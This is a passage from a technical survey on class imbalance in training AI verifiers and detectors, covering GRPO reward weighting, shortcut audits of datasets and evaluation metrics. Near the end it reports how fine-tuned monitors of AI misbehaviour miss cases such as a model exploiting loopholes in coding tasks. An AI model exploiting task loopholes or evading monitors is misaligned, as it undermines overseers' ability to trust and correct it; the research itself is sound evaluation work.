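$$\pi P_1\,\frac{0.35}{\pi} + (1-\pi)P_2\,\frac{0.35}{1-\pi} = 0.35\,(P_1+P_2)$$

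With the team's ordinary reward of 0.7, a balanced set gives exactly the same average reward, since half its cases average 0.7 × P1 and the other half average 0.7 × P2. Always answering False now earns an average of 0.35 whatever the label mix, and so does tossing a coin.

The weights have to change with π as the solver improves. When 10% of solutions are correct, the two rewards are 3.5 and 0.39. At 45%, the share late in the team's training, they are 0.78 and 0.64. If the early weights were still in use at that point, recall on correct solutions would count about seven times as much as recall on wrong ones, and the rewards would strongly favor accepting everything. The paper doesn't explain how the team estimated π as it changed.

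### How GRPO cancels a weight

The proof is about expected reward, which GRPO does not maximize directly. Suppose every rollout in a group judges the same correct solution, a right verdict earns w, and a share p of the verdicts are right. The mean reward is wp and the standard deviation is w√(p(1 − p)), so a right verdict has the advantage

$$\frac{w-wp}{w\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

Normalizing advantages cancels a constant positive weight on the reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves in general that multiplying a reward by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, leaves its normalized advantages unchanged. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports the same effect in training AI agents. When its experiments varied the size of a small extra reward tenfold, the scale of the resulting advantages stayed between about 7 and 9, with no trend.

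Yang and colleagues' weights still affected the advantages partly because they put solutions and verdicts into the same group. Suppose a group has five solutions, one of them correct and worth 1, and five verdicts on a correct solution, two of them right. At the ordinary reward of 0.7, the advantage of a right verdict exceeds that of a wrong one by 1.87. Raising the reward to 3.5 widens this gap only to 2.53. If the five verdicts are instead on a wrong solution and a right verdict earns 0.39, the gap is 1.24. A roughly ninefold difference in reward therefore produces only about a twofold difference in the gap.

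As a side effect, the large weight cuts the advantage of the one correct solution in the first group from 2.03 to 0.14, so the model learns less about solving problems. This may partly explain why the weights helped less than matched pairs did in the comparison described earlier.

A developer can preserve the weight by not dividing by the standard deviation. Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdsWorldEngine*, did this when training a model to decide, Yes or No, whether to show an ad during a conversation with an assistant. A right decision earns 1, missing an opportunity costs 1, and showing an unwanted ad costs 2. If k of G rollouts earn the higher reward H and the rest earn L, subtracting the mean alone gives a right decision the advantage

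$$\frac{G-k}{G}\,(H-L)$$

The difference H − L is 2 when the right answer is Yes and 3 when it is No, so the update still penalizes showing an unwanted ad more than withholding an appropriate one. Under these rewards, showing an ad is the better choice only when the model is more than 60% sure the ad is appropriate. The paper's main result, a 22% rise in revenue per thousand impressions, is for the whole advertising system, so it doesn't measure how much this change contributed.

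Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the training signal for a verifier close to collapse. Bay and Yearick and *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) both show that each case's update then has strength p(1 − p), as in plain policy gradient, where p is the probability of a right verdict. This strength fades faster than GRPO's as right verdicts become rare.

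### Square-root weights on the advantages

Multiplying the advantages after normalization avoids both problems. The detector methods CAPO and VULPO do this, and so does *RL Tango*, which used it to fix the verifier that rejected everything. Each verdict's advantage is multiplied by a factor that depends on whether the solution was correct. The factor is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions with that label.

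Suppose a batch of 256 contains 240 wrong solutions and 16 correct ones. The factors are proportional to 1/√240 and 1/√16, so each correct solution gets 3.9 times the weight of a wrong one. But there are 15 times as many wrong solutions, so their total weight is still 3.9 times that of the correct ones. Factors inversely proportional to the number of solutions in each group would have made the total weights equal.

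Whether partial correction is enough depends on how well the verifier already distinguishes correct solutions from wrong ones. The verifier in the theory section answered True on 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, and GRPO's push was about 2.1 times as strong on each correct solution as on each wrong one. Without weights, training reduces this verifier's bias toward False only if at least 32% of the solutions are correct. Square-root weights lower that threshold to about 18%, and full weights remove it. At 10% correct solutions, *RL Tango*'s square-root weights would therefore slow the verifier's drift toward False but not reverse it.

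The team smoothed the counts with a moving average whose decay factor was 0.8. If the factor has its usual meaning, each new batch contributes a fifth of the average, and its influence halves in about three verifier updates. The smoothing prevents one batch with very few correct solutions from suddenly changing the weights, while still letting the weights adjust as the solver changes.

*RL Tango* has no ablation of the weights in the main text or the appendices. The finished verifier had not collapsed, since it scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, where rejecting everything would score close to zero. However, the team also trained the verifier for 40 steps before it began to guide the solver, and the solver's improvement evened out the labels over time. The weights may have mattered mainly by slowing the drift toward collapse until the labels evened out.

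### Unequal rewards as a control

Developers sometimes want a verifier that favors accepting solutions or one that favors rejecting them. Yang and colleagues set the reward at 0.6 for accepting a correct solution and 0.8 for rejecting a wrong one, then swapped the two values. In the first setting, accepting a solution has the higher expected reward only if its chance of being correct is above 57%. Swapping the rewards lowers this threshold to 43%.

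The higher reward for rejection raised precision (the share of accepted solutions that were correct) and lowered recall on correct solutions. Swapping the rewards had the opposite effect. The team observed this on all five test sets but reports the effect sizes only in charts. In groups that contained only verdicts on one solution, GRPO would have cancelled the difference between 0.6 and 0.8, so the effect presumably came from the mixed groups.

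A similar control lowered the balanced accuracy of the judge of competition programs in *Beyond the Verdict* from about 83% to 78% on the harder test programs. Two matched runs differed in the penalty for accepting a faulty program, which was 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. The penalty raised precision from 77.8% to 81.0% but lowered recall from 76.7% to 62.9%. The test had 210 correct and 420 faulty programs, so these figures imply that the model trained with the penalty accepted 15 fewer faulty programs and rejected 29 more correct ones. The team trained its final model without the penalty.

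GRPO's normalization could leave this penalty in place because the reward had more than two levels. Rejecting a faulty program earned only 0.05 by itself. The model earned another 0.05 if its script ran, 0.10 if the script produced a legal input, 0.75 if that input made the program fail, and 0.05 if the failure was of the right type. Accepting a correct program earned 1.

These reward levels also have much of the effect of label weights. In training, 85% of the programs were faulty, so a reward for the verdict alone would have averaged 0.85 for always rejecting and 0.15 for always accepting. With these levels, a model that always rejects and attaches a legal but harmless input averages 0.17, almost the same as the 0.15 for always accepting. Finding the bugs earns a much higher reward than either strategy. Training raised verdict accuracy on the 900 test programs from 71.4% to 87.4%, but the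 baseline was the untrained model with the same tools, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the rest of the training.

### F1 as a reward

The F1 score doesn't count true negatives, which makes it a natural reward when most labels are negative. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that checks a user interface against roughly 10 to 18 design principles, of which one to three are violated. If two of 14 principles are violated, marking none as violated is 86% accurate but has an F1 of 0. Marking all of them as violated has an F1 of 0.25, so an F1 reward slightly favors that default instead.

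F1 is much less useful for a single verdict. A case whose true label is negative can't contain a true positive, so its F1 is either zero or undefined, and the developer has to choose a value for a correct negative answer. That choice made Su and colleagues' hallucination detectors lean toward empty lists. The problem doesn't arise in the interface data because every example contains at least one violation.

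F1 doesn't guarantee a balance between the two kinds of error either. In *Trustworthiness-as-Reward*, Zhao, Shen and Pan used F1 as the reward to train a 7B model to assign medical abstracts to any of 15 categories. When the model answered without written reasoning, reinforcement learning after supervised training left F1 at 0.82, but precision rose from 0.82 to 0.87 and recall fell from 0.82 to 0.78. The model became more cautious without losing reward. Zhao and colleagues didn't train a model with accuracy as the reward, so their results don't show whether F1 works better.

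### Confidence in the reward

In Pandey and Jin's BinaryPPO, by contrast, the sign of the reward depends on whether the model's verdict was right, and the size depends on the logarithm of the probability the model gave that verdict. The loss also contains a supervised term for the correct label and an entropy term that discourages extreme confidence.

The printed reward formula conflicts with this description. It multiplies the logarithm of a probability, which is negative, by a positive sign for a right verdict and a negative sign for a wrong one, so right verdicts get negative rewards and wrong verdicts get positive ones. Reversing the sign doesn't fully solve the problem, because a confident mistake would then be penalized less than an unconfident one. The formula alone doesn't show which reward the experiments used.

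BinaryPPO reached 94% to 99% accuracy in nearly every test on eight datasets. Its plain PPO baseline scored 39.97% on a fact-checking dataset with both Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Two different models would be unlikely to get identical scores unless each gave a single verdict for every case, so these baselines had probably collapsed. BinaryPPO evidently avoided that, but the reason may be its supervised term, which still produces large gradients on confident mistakes.

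The ablations don't isolate the effect of the confidence reward. Plain PPO averaged about 67% accuracy with Qwen and 72% with Gemma, a version labelled "equal data sampling" averaged about 82% and 91%, and the full method averaged about 97% with both. If the "equal data sampling" version is plain PPO on balanced data, balancing alone recovered half or more of the gain. But the paper describes that version both as adding balanced sampling and as removing it. Without the entropy term, accuracy fell as low as 2%. Always answering "true" or always answering "false" would score far higher on most of these datasets, so those models must have been giving reversed or invalid answers.

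Results on new data were much weaker. The Qwen model scored 97% on a causal-reasoning dataset and 50% on a newly generated version of it. On content moderation, models trained on one dataset scored between 54% and 62% on another. The models may largely have memorized their datasets, in which case their high scores would be little evidence that the method makes a model examine each case.

### A fixed reward for lucky guesses

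SignBalance, the fixed-advantage method by Wang, Basu and colleagues described in the theory section, also balances two classes, but its classes are rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, regardless of the true label. In a group with n₊ correct and n₋ incorrect rollouts, each correct rollout gets the fixed advantage c and each incorrect one gets −c × n₊/n₋, so the advantages sum to zero. If only one of 16 rollouts is correct, its advantage is c, whereas GRPO would give it 3.87.

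The method did best on mathematics questions with few possible answers. With a 0.5B model, it scored 71.9% on SAT questions, compared with 65.6% for GRPO. All the scores on that test are consistent with a set of 64 questions, so the gain would be four questions. On MATH-500, where answers are open-ended, it scored 53.6% and GRPO scored 56.6%. The cancelling totals mattered, since a version with +c and −c for every rollout averaged 1.5 points lower than the full method across eight tests. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) likewise recommends equal total weight on successes and failures when neither gives a clearly better signal.

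Wang and colleagues didn't test SignBalance on a verifier, where it could worsen a bias toward one answer. When groups are large and each rollout is only a verdict, SignBalance pushes toward a case's label with strength p, the share of rollouts that are right. Suppose a verifier ignores the solutions and answers True 30% of the time on a balanced set. GRPO pushes equally hard in both directions, and the pushes cancel. SignBalance pushes toward True with strength 0.3 on the correct solutions and toward False with strength 0.7 on the wrong ones, so the verifier moves further toward False. Computing the ratio n₊/n₋ over the whole batch would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues define the counts within each group.

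### Large weights or fewer examples

Giving a few examples large weights makes training noisier, because their peculiarities count for more. A standard estimate of the cost is the effective number of cases, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Unweighted, that many cases would give an equally noisy average. For the batch of 240 wrong and 16 correct solutions, the figures are:

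| Treatment | Solutions judged | Pull of wrong solutions relative to correct ones | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 256 | 15 | 256 |
| Square-root weights | 256 | 3.9 | 190 |
| Full weights | 256 | 1 | 60 |
| Drop wrong solutions until the counts match | 32 | 1 | 32 |

Full weighting is less noisy than dropping examples, but the model has to judge eight times as many solutions for an effective sample size less than twice as large. Square-root weighting keeps the noise low but gives up most of the correction. Full weighting also magnifies labelling errors, since one wrong solution mislabelled as correct would count as much as 15 solutions labelled incorrect. Clipping doesn't prevent this at first because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it doesn't limit the advantage.

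When correct solutions are scarce and fixed in number, as with vulnerabilities that experts have confirmed by hand, weighting makes better use of the data but carries the same risk of memorization as repeating them. Correct solutions are seldom that scarce when a verifier trains alongside a solver. In *RL Tango*, the solver generated 3,840 solutions between verifier updates. Even if only one in 16 were correct, that would give 240 correct solutions, more than the 128 needed for a balanced batch of 256 without weighting.

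## Dataset audits: labels that can be guessed without judging the case

Rebalancing and reweighting even out the labels across a whole training set or batch, but a model can still guess labels if they are uneven within groups of cases that it can easily recognize.

### Balanced overall but not within groups

Suppose a verifier trains on 1,000 solutions, half to easy problems and half to hard ones. 90% of the solutions to easy problems are correct, compared with 10% of the solutions to hard ones. Overall, 500 are correct and 500 are wrong, so a model that always gives the same verdict earns an average reward of 0.50. But a model that answers True on every easy problem and False on every hard one is right 90% of the time without reading the solutions.

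Balanced accuracy doesn't expose this shortcut. The model accepts 450 of the 500 correct solutions and rejects 450 of the 500 wrong ones, so both recalls are 90%. Reweighting the labels can't correct it either, because the two labels are already equally common.

The earlier theory applies to each group separately. If a model recognizes a problem's difficulty but ignores the solution, training pushes it toward True on easy problems and False on hard ones, as it would on two separate 90/10 sets. It ends up giving every solution in a group the same verdict, so it misjudges every wrong solution to an easy problem and every correct solution to a hard one. When a solver makes many attempts at a hard problem, this verifier rejects them all and can't help choose among them.

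Hallucination detectors can use the length of a response to guess its label, as other classifiers can use difficulty. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that on one dataset the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of a model's responses to 85% in the longest fifth. For models that interpret chest X-rays, *HalluCXR* (2026) found that a predictor using only length reached an AUC of 0.843. (AUC is the chance that a random hallucinated response gets a higher score than a random clean one, so random scores give 0.5.) Adding the model's confidence and the type of question raised the AUC only to 0.858. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more elaborate detectors.

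Length is a reasonable warning sign because a longer response has more room for mistakes, but it doesn't show whether a particular statement is true. One way to check whether a detector relies on length is to score it on responses of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) split responses into four length groups, with base rates from 45% to 70%. Its detector had an AUC of at least 0.955 in each group, which it could hardly have reached from length alone.

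### Heimdall and the difficulty of the problem

Shi and Jin dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all wrong, arguing that these would teach their verifier, Heimdall, to judge solutions by the problem's difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote the solutions, and Heimdall received only the summary that followed that model's long reasoning.

Their only direct test of the argument is a run without this filter, which fell steadily behind. They show the result as a curve, with no final figures or repeated runs. They also don't report how many problems the filter removed or how it changed the mix of labels, so some of the benefit may have come from a more even mix.

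Shi and Jin's result is more convincing because they apparently did not filter the test problems, which came from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Guessing from difficulty would therefore have improved accuracy on the test as well, yet the verifier trained on unfiltered problems still did worse.

They also used the 2024 test to choose the best checkpoint, which probably makes the reported 94.5% slightly too high. With a majority vote over many verdicts, accuracy levelled off at about 97.5% on the 2024 problems and 96.0% on the 2025 problems. There is some evidence that Heimdall's verdicts depended on what the solutions said. On four of the 2025 problems, only one of the solver's 256 solutions was correct, and Heimdall identified it for one of those problems. A verifier that judged by difficulty would have rejected that solution along with the rest.

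The filter removes only the extreme cases. In the example with easy and hard problems, suppose each solution to an easy problem has a 90% chance of being correct. About 19% of the easy problems would then have all 16 solutions correct, and about 19% of the hard ones would have none correct. After the filter removed these problems, guessing from difficulty would still be right about 88% of the time. The filter has a much larger effect on a real set in which many problems are far too easy or far too hard for the solver.

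Problem difficulty doesn't seem to determine verifiers' verdicts in general. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared 15 verifiers in three domains and found that they recognized correct solutions more reliably on easier problems, but their recall on wrong solutions showed no consistent trend. If they had accepted solutions just because the problems were easy, they would also have accepted more of the wrong ones. A weaker bias toward accepting solutions to easy problems is still possible, because mistakes on those problems should also be easier to spot, which could offset the bias.

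### Hiding part of the input

A partial-input audit can reveal cues that nobody suspected, as well as ones a developer might think to check, such as difficulty and length. The developer trains a simple classifier on a part of the input that shouldn't be enough to settle the label, such as the problem without the solution, or only the solution's length, source or format. If the classifier's accuracy on new cases is clearly higher than the share of the most common label, the label can be guessed from that part better than from the base rate alone. In the example above, a classifier shown only the problems could reach 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for always giving the same verdict. All the solutions to one problem should go in the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the classifier can memorize how often the solver succeeded on each problem.

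The method comes from older research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

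The workers often used words such as "nobody" and "no" in contradictions, and their neutral hypotheses tended to be longer. The leading models of the time seem to have benefited from these patterns. The best of three scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set but 72.7% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong.

Other audits found the same problem in more datasets. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), a hypothesis-only model significantly outperformed the majority rate on six of ten datasets. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021), such a model scored 62.6% on a clinical dataset with perfectly balanced labels, where the majority rate was 33.3%. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar cues in hypotheses that language models wrote, so replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't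 solve the problem. This matters for verifiers and detectors, which often train on text from other models.

### Detectors that could have guessed from the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, applied the idea to detectors that use a model's internal activations, taken just before it answers a question, to predict whether the answer will be correct. The label is True if the answer is correct. They replaced the activations of Llama-3-8B with the output of a text encoder given only the question. With just 22.7 million parameters, the encoder can represent the topic and form of a question but contains little information about what Llama has learned.

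| Dataset | Share of the more common label | Accuracy from the question alone |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 54.3% True | 73.3% |
| Mintaka | 55.0% True | 63.5% |
| HaluEval | 62.5% False | 68.6% |
| HotpotQA | 67.3% False | 72.5% |
| SimpleQuestion | 80.2% False | 82.4% |
| Explain | 68.4% False | 65.7% |

ParaRel's labels are almost balanced overall, but they are the easiest to guess from the question alone. Llama's success rate was close to 0 or 1 in many subject areas, so the topic of a question often predicts the label. When the training and test sets had no topics in common, accuracy from the question alone fell to 55.1%, below the 60.5% share of True labels in the new test set. The AUC of a detector using Llama's activations also fell, from 0.888 to 0.703, so much of its earlier success must have depended on having seen the topics before.

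Seo and colleagues treat the questions in every dataset as giving away more about the labels than the label mix alone, because the question-only classifier's accuracy always exceeds the share of True labels. That baseline is too weak when most labels are False, since always answering False would score higher. On Explain, always answering False would have been more accurate than the classifier. The classifier's AUC of 0.694 shows that the questions still carried some information about the labels, though not enough for it to beat that constant answer.

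Vulnerability datasets also contain superficial cues to their labels. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) trained a classifier on how often each word appeared in a function, with no information about the order or structure of the code. It reached an F1 of 0.86 on the BigVul dataset, where the best published detector had 0.96, and 63% accuracy on Devign, where the best had 68%. On DiverseVul its F1 was only 0.11, against 0.48 for the best detector, so the problem varies a great deal between datasets. Word counts can also be real evidence of a vulnerability, since some functions are dangerous to call.

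The team's manual checks suggest why cues would matter so much in this field. In samples from the three datasets, about half of the functions labelled vulnerable did not contain the flaw. All 151 that did were vulnerable only because of something outside the function, such as how other code calls it. A detector that sees a single function therefore has too little evidence to decide, and by the likelihood-ratio rule it should follow the base rate for similar-looking functions.

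### When a judge uses the cue

A successful audit shows that a model could guess the labels but doesn't establish that it does, as Risse and colleagues note about their own results. To test whether a model relies on a cue, a tester can change the cue, leave the rest of the case alone, and see whether the verdict changes. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) altered code to measure how far five vulnerability detectors depended on features that merely correlate with flaws. Recall fell by up to 29% for detectors that represent code as a graph.

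The clearest case involves judges that name the faulty step in an AI agent's run instead of answering True or False. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of a text-game agent, each with one error inserted by the dataset's creators. Finding the error should require comparing steps. For instance, a claim that a book is ready to be placed is wrong only because the agent hasn't found the book. Yet a simple word-based classifier that scored each step separately found all 311 errors, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of them. An even easier cue was that the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of the runs, a side effect of how the errors had been inserted.

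Xu and Gao then fine-tuned two small Qwen models on the labels. These judges scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, so the text no longer stopped there, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on these labels, lost at most 9 points. The fine-tuned judges rarely moved their answer to the new end of the reasoning, so checking only for that change would not have revealed that they relied on where the text stopped.

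The fine-tuning was supervised, but a reward for naming the right step would reinforce reliance on the cue just as much. The result also suggests a risk in making wrong examples by inserting errors into correct work. On another benchmark, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 65.7% of inserted errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. Subject matter may explain part of that contrast, because all of the coding failures had inserted errors.

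### Cues that matched pairs leave behind

Matched pairs give both labels the same mix of topics and difficulty, but they don't remove cues in the solutions themselves. In SNLI, every premise came with one hypothesis for each label, and the hypotheses still contained cues to the label.

A verifier trained on matched pairs could learn to distrust long solutions. Shi and Jin cite work which found that correct solutions are often shorter than wrong ones to the same problem, and giving shorter solutions more weight improved majority voting when there were few solutions to choose from. The verifier could also learn to rely on style, especially if the correct solutions come from a textbook and the wrong ones from a model. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to classify emotions in texts whose formality was linked to the label. Its accuracy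 fell from 89.1% to 30.2% when they reversed the link.

In vulnerability detection, the pair is usually a flawed function and its patched version. Nie and colleagues tried using only patched functions as the benign examples for VulnLLM-R and found that the model easily learned shortcuts. The patched code differed by only a few lines, and in most datasets the only change was one added assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition fails. Some patches also failed to remove the flaw, so their "benign" labels were wrong. The team added ordinary functions that had no vulnerable version. The attempt used supervised training and the paper gives no figures for it, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how severe it is.

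Suppose half of the patches add an assertion and none of the other code contains one. A model can then answer "safe" when it sees an assertion and "vulnerable" otherwise, without working out what the assertion protects. It gets every vulnerable function and half of the patched ones right, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If ordinary functions without assertions replace half of the patched ones, the same rule is right only 62.5% of the time.

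But the ordinary functions bring back the differences in topic and length that pairing had removed. Deleting the tell-tale examples isn't a safe alternative. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that removing every contradiction containing "no" makes the word a sign of the other labels. They suggested spreading each cue across the labels instead. For code, that could mean adding irrelevant assertions to some of the vulnerable functions, then repeating the audit to see whether assertions still predict the label.

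### A case where a strong shortcut helped

Evening out a cue doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the real task. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained very small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to say whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The shortcut was to report whether the largest integer is odd or even. They varied how often the shortcut was right in training, then tested the models only on sequences where it is wrong. They counted a run as a success if the model got all 2,048 of these sequences right at some point in training.

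| Shortcut right in training | Two layers, two attention heads | One layer, one attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 0 of 30 runs | 10 of 30 runs |
| 70% of examples | 13 of 30 runs | 2 of 30 runs |
| 90% of examples | 23 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 runs |

The larger models did best when the shortcut was strongest, while the smaller ones kept relying on it. Chou and Hoang propose that once a model has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it produce almost no gradient, so the exceptions drive most of the further learning. In the larger models at 90%, the exceptions' gradients were about 17 times as large as those of the other examples. A second layer may then let the model learn the sum without first unlearning the shortcut. At 50% the shortcut is useless, so the larger models failed there because they didn't learn the sum at all.

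The size of network needed differed between versions of the task. On an easier version with smaller integers, two-layer models with two heads succeeded every time, even at 50%. On a harder version with three labels, a one-layer model did better than any two-layer one. Some models also succeeded only temporarily, particularly with stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights).

This result concerns how often a feature agrees with the label in supervised training, not how many examples carry each label, so it doesn't contradict the case for balancing True and False. The proposed mechanism may not apply to GRPO, because GRPO lacks supervised training's larger updates on cases that the model gets confidently wrong.

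## Evaluation tests: telling a guess from a judgment

A test score, like an average reward, can fail to show that a classifier is guessing. Only some of the metrics that appear to solve this problem actually do.

### Three classifiers on two test sets

Three hypothetical classifiers label the same 1,000 test cases. The first always answers False. The second ignores the cases and answers True at random 10% of the time, which was the share of True labels in its training data. The third reads each case and correctly labels 80% of the True cases and 80% of the False cases.

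The table counts True as the positive class. With TP and TN for right True and False verdicts, and FP and FN for wrong ones, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). The Matthews correlation measures how closely verdicts follow labels, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right):

$$\frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

| Classifier | False labels in test set | Accuracy | Recall on True | Recall on False | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
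|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always False | 90% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Random, 10% True | 90% | 82% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Real judge | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Always False | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Random, 10% True | 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0.17 | 0 |
| Real judge | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

On the unequal set, the only classifier that really judges the examples has the lowest accuracy. The two recalls and balanced accuracy don't depend on the label mix. The Matthews correlation does, but a random guesser scores 0 on any mix. For a classifier that always gives the same verdict, the formula divides zero by zero, and the result is set to 0 by convention.

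A verifier's accuracy should therefore be reported alongside the accuracy of always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is higher. Pan and colleagues report that CoVerRL raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at verifying its answers to 2024 AIME problems from 12.9% to 58.8%. The trained model solved 14.6% of those problems at the first attempt. If the verifier was judging those attempts, rejecting all of them would have been right about 85% of the time. On MATH500, where the model solved 76.8%, verification accuracy was 86.5%, about 10 points better than accepting everything. The AIME figure doesn't prove that the verifier was guessing, since a verifier that can tell right answers from wrong ones but accepts too readily would also do badly on a set of mostly wrong answers.

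### Where F1 misleads

F1 gives no credit for right False verdicts, so always answering False scores 0. Always answering True does much better. If a share π of the cases are True, it scores

$$\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

Always answering True gives an F1 score of 0.67 when half the cases are True and 0.95 when 90% are. A judge that is right 80% of the time scores 0.88 on the second set, which is lower than the score for always answering True.

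F1 also depends on which label counts as positive. On the set with 90% False labels, the judge's 1,000 verdicts give an F1 of 0.44 if True is positive and 0.88 if False is. Since verifier and detector papers define the positive class differently, their F1 scores aren't comparable. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning about text and images, averages the F1 scores for the two classes. By that average, always answering True scores 0.47 on a set with 90% True labels, and the judge scores 0.66.

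The label mix can also distort an F1 curve during training. *RL Tango* plots its verifier's F1 on training data, where the share of correct solutions changes as the solver improves. If correct solutions are the positive class and the verifier's accuracy stays at 80% on both correct and incorrect solutions, its F1 would still rise from 0.44 when 10% of solutions are correct to 0.78 when 45% are. Some of the rise in such a curve may therefore come from improvement in the solver.

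### The ProcessBench score

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, also use the name F1, but for the score described earlier, the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on flawed solutions (a) and on correct ones (b):

$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Approving every solution makes a zero, and finding fault with every solution makes b zero, so both strategies score zero whatever the mix of correct and flawed solutions. This matters because the mix differs between the benchmark's four parts. Of the solutions to grade-school problems, 193 of 400 are correct throughout, compared with 241 of 1,000 on Omni-MATH, the hardest part.

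Some of the models that Zheng, Zhang and colleagues tested gave nearly the same verdict on every solution. On Olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct approved 99.1% of correct solutions and found 2.1% of the errors, for a score of 4.1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite bias, approving 1.5% of correct solutions and locating 32.4% of errors, for a score of 2.8. Both accuracies should accompany the score, because it doesn't show which way a model is biased.

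Those figures come from majority votes over eight responses. With one response per solution, Qwen2.5-Coder judged 13.3% of correct solutions and 0.0% of flawed ones accurately. Most of its single responses probably contained no usable answer, and the vote hid this. An evaluation should count invalid answers separately, because they can otherwise look like a bias toward one label.

The harmonic mean can also rank two models in the opposite order from the plain average. On the same problems, QwQ-32B-Preview was right on 61.4% of flawed solutions and 54.6% of correct ones, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was right on 38.7% and 92.6%. QwQ has the higher harmonic mean, 57.8 against 54.6, but the lower plain average, 58.0% against 65.7%. Neither average is enough to tell whether QwQ was better at detecting errors or only more willing to report them.

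### Misses and false alarms

Reporting two error rates separately avoids having to choose how to average them. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors that decide whether another model has misbehaved, for example by writing insecure code or exploiting a loophole in its task. The miss rate is the share of misbehavior that the monitor fails to flag, or 100% minus the recall on misbehavior. The false alarm rate is the share of benign behavior that it flags, or 100% minus the recall on benign behavior.

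A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of 0. Yang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on question-answering examples of sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) and bias, and the resulting monitor came close to flagging everything. It missed little in almost every category, but its false alarm rates ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. With no misses and a false alarm rate of 0.93, balanced accuracy would be 53.5%.

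Fine-tuning on insecure code, by contrast, cut the miss rate on test cases of the same type from 0.59 to 0.00 with a false alarm rate of only 0.03, for a balanced accuracy of 98.5%. Yet this monitor missed 86% of the cases in which a model exploited a loophole in a coding task. Comparing only miss rates would have favored the monitor that flagged nearly everything.

Across the 22 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.54, so models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms. Similarly, asking monitors to quote evidence for an accusation reduced misses on safety violations but sharply increased false alarms. Much of the difference between monitors seems to come from how readily they accuse. Psychology already had a method for measuring this separately.

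### Separating ability from bias

Signal detection theory assumes that each case gives the judge some amount of evidence for True, and that the judge answers True when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence from True and from False cases, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, with 0 meaning no bias. If H is the share of True cases judged True and F is the share of False cases judged True,

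$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84.

The judge that is right 80% of the time on each label has H = 0.8 and F = 0.2, so its d′ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and its c is 0. A second judge accepts only 50% of True cases and 4.6% of False ones. Its d′ is also 1.68 (0 + 1.68), but its c is 0.84, which means it tells True from False equally well while leaning toward False. Its balanced accuracy is about 73%, compared with 80% for the first judge, so a fall in balanced accuracy doesn't prove that a model has become worse at telling cases apart.

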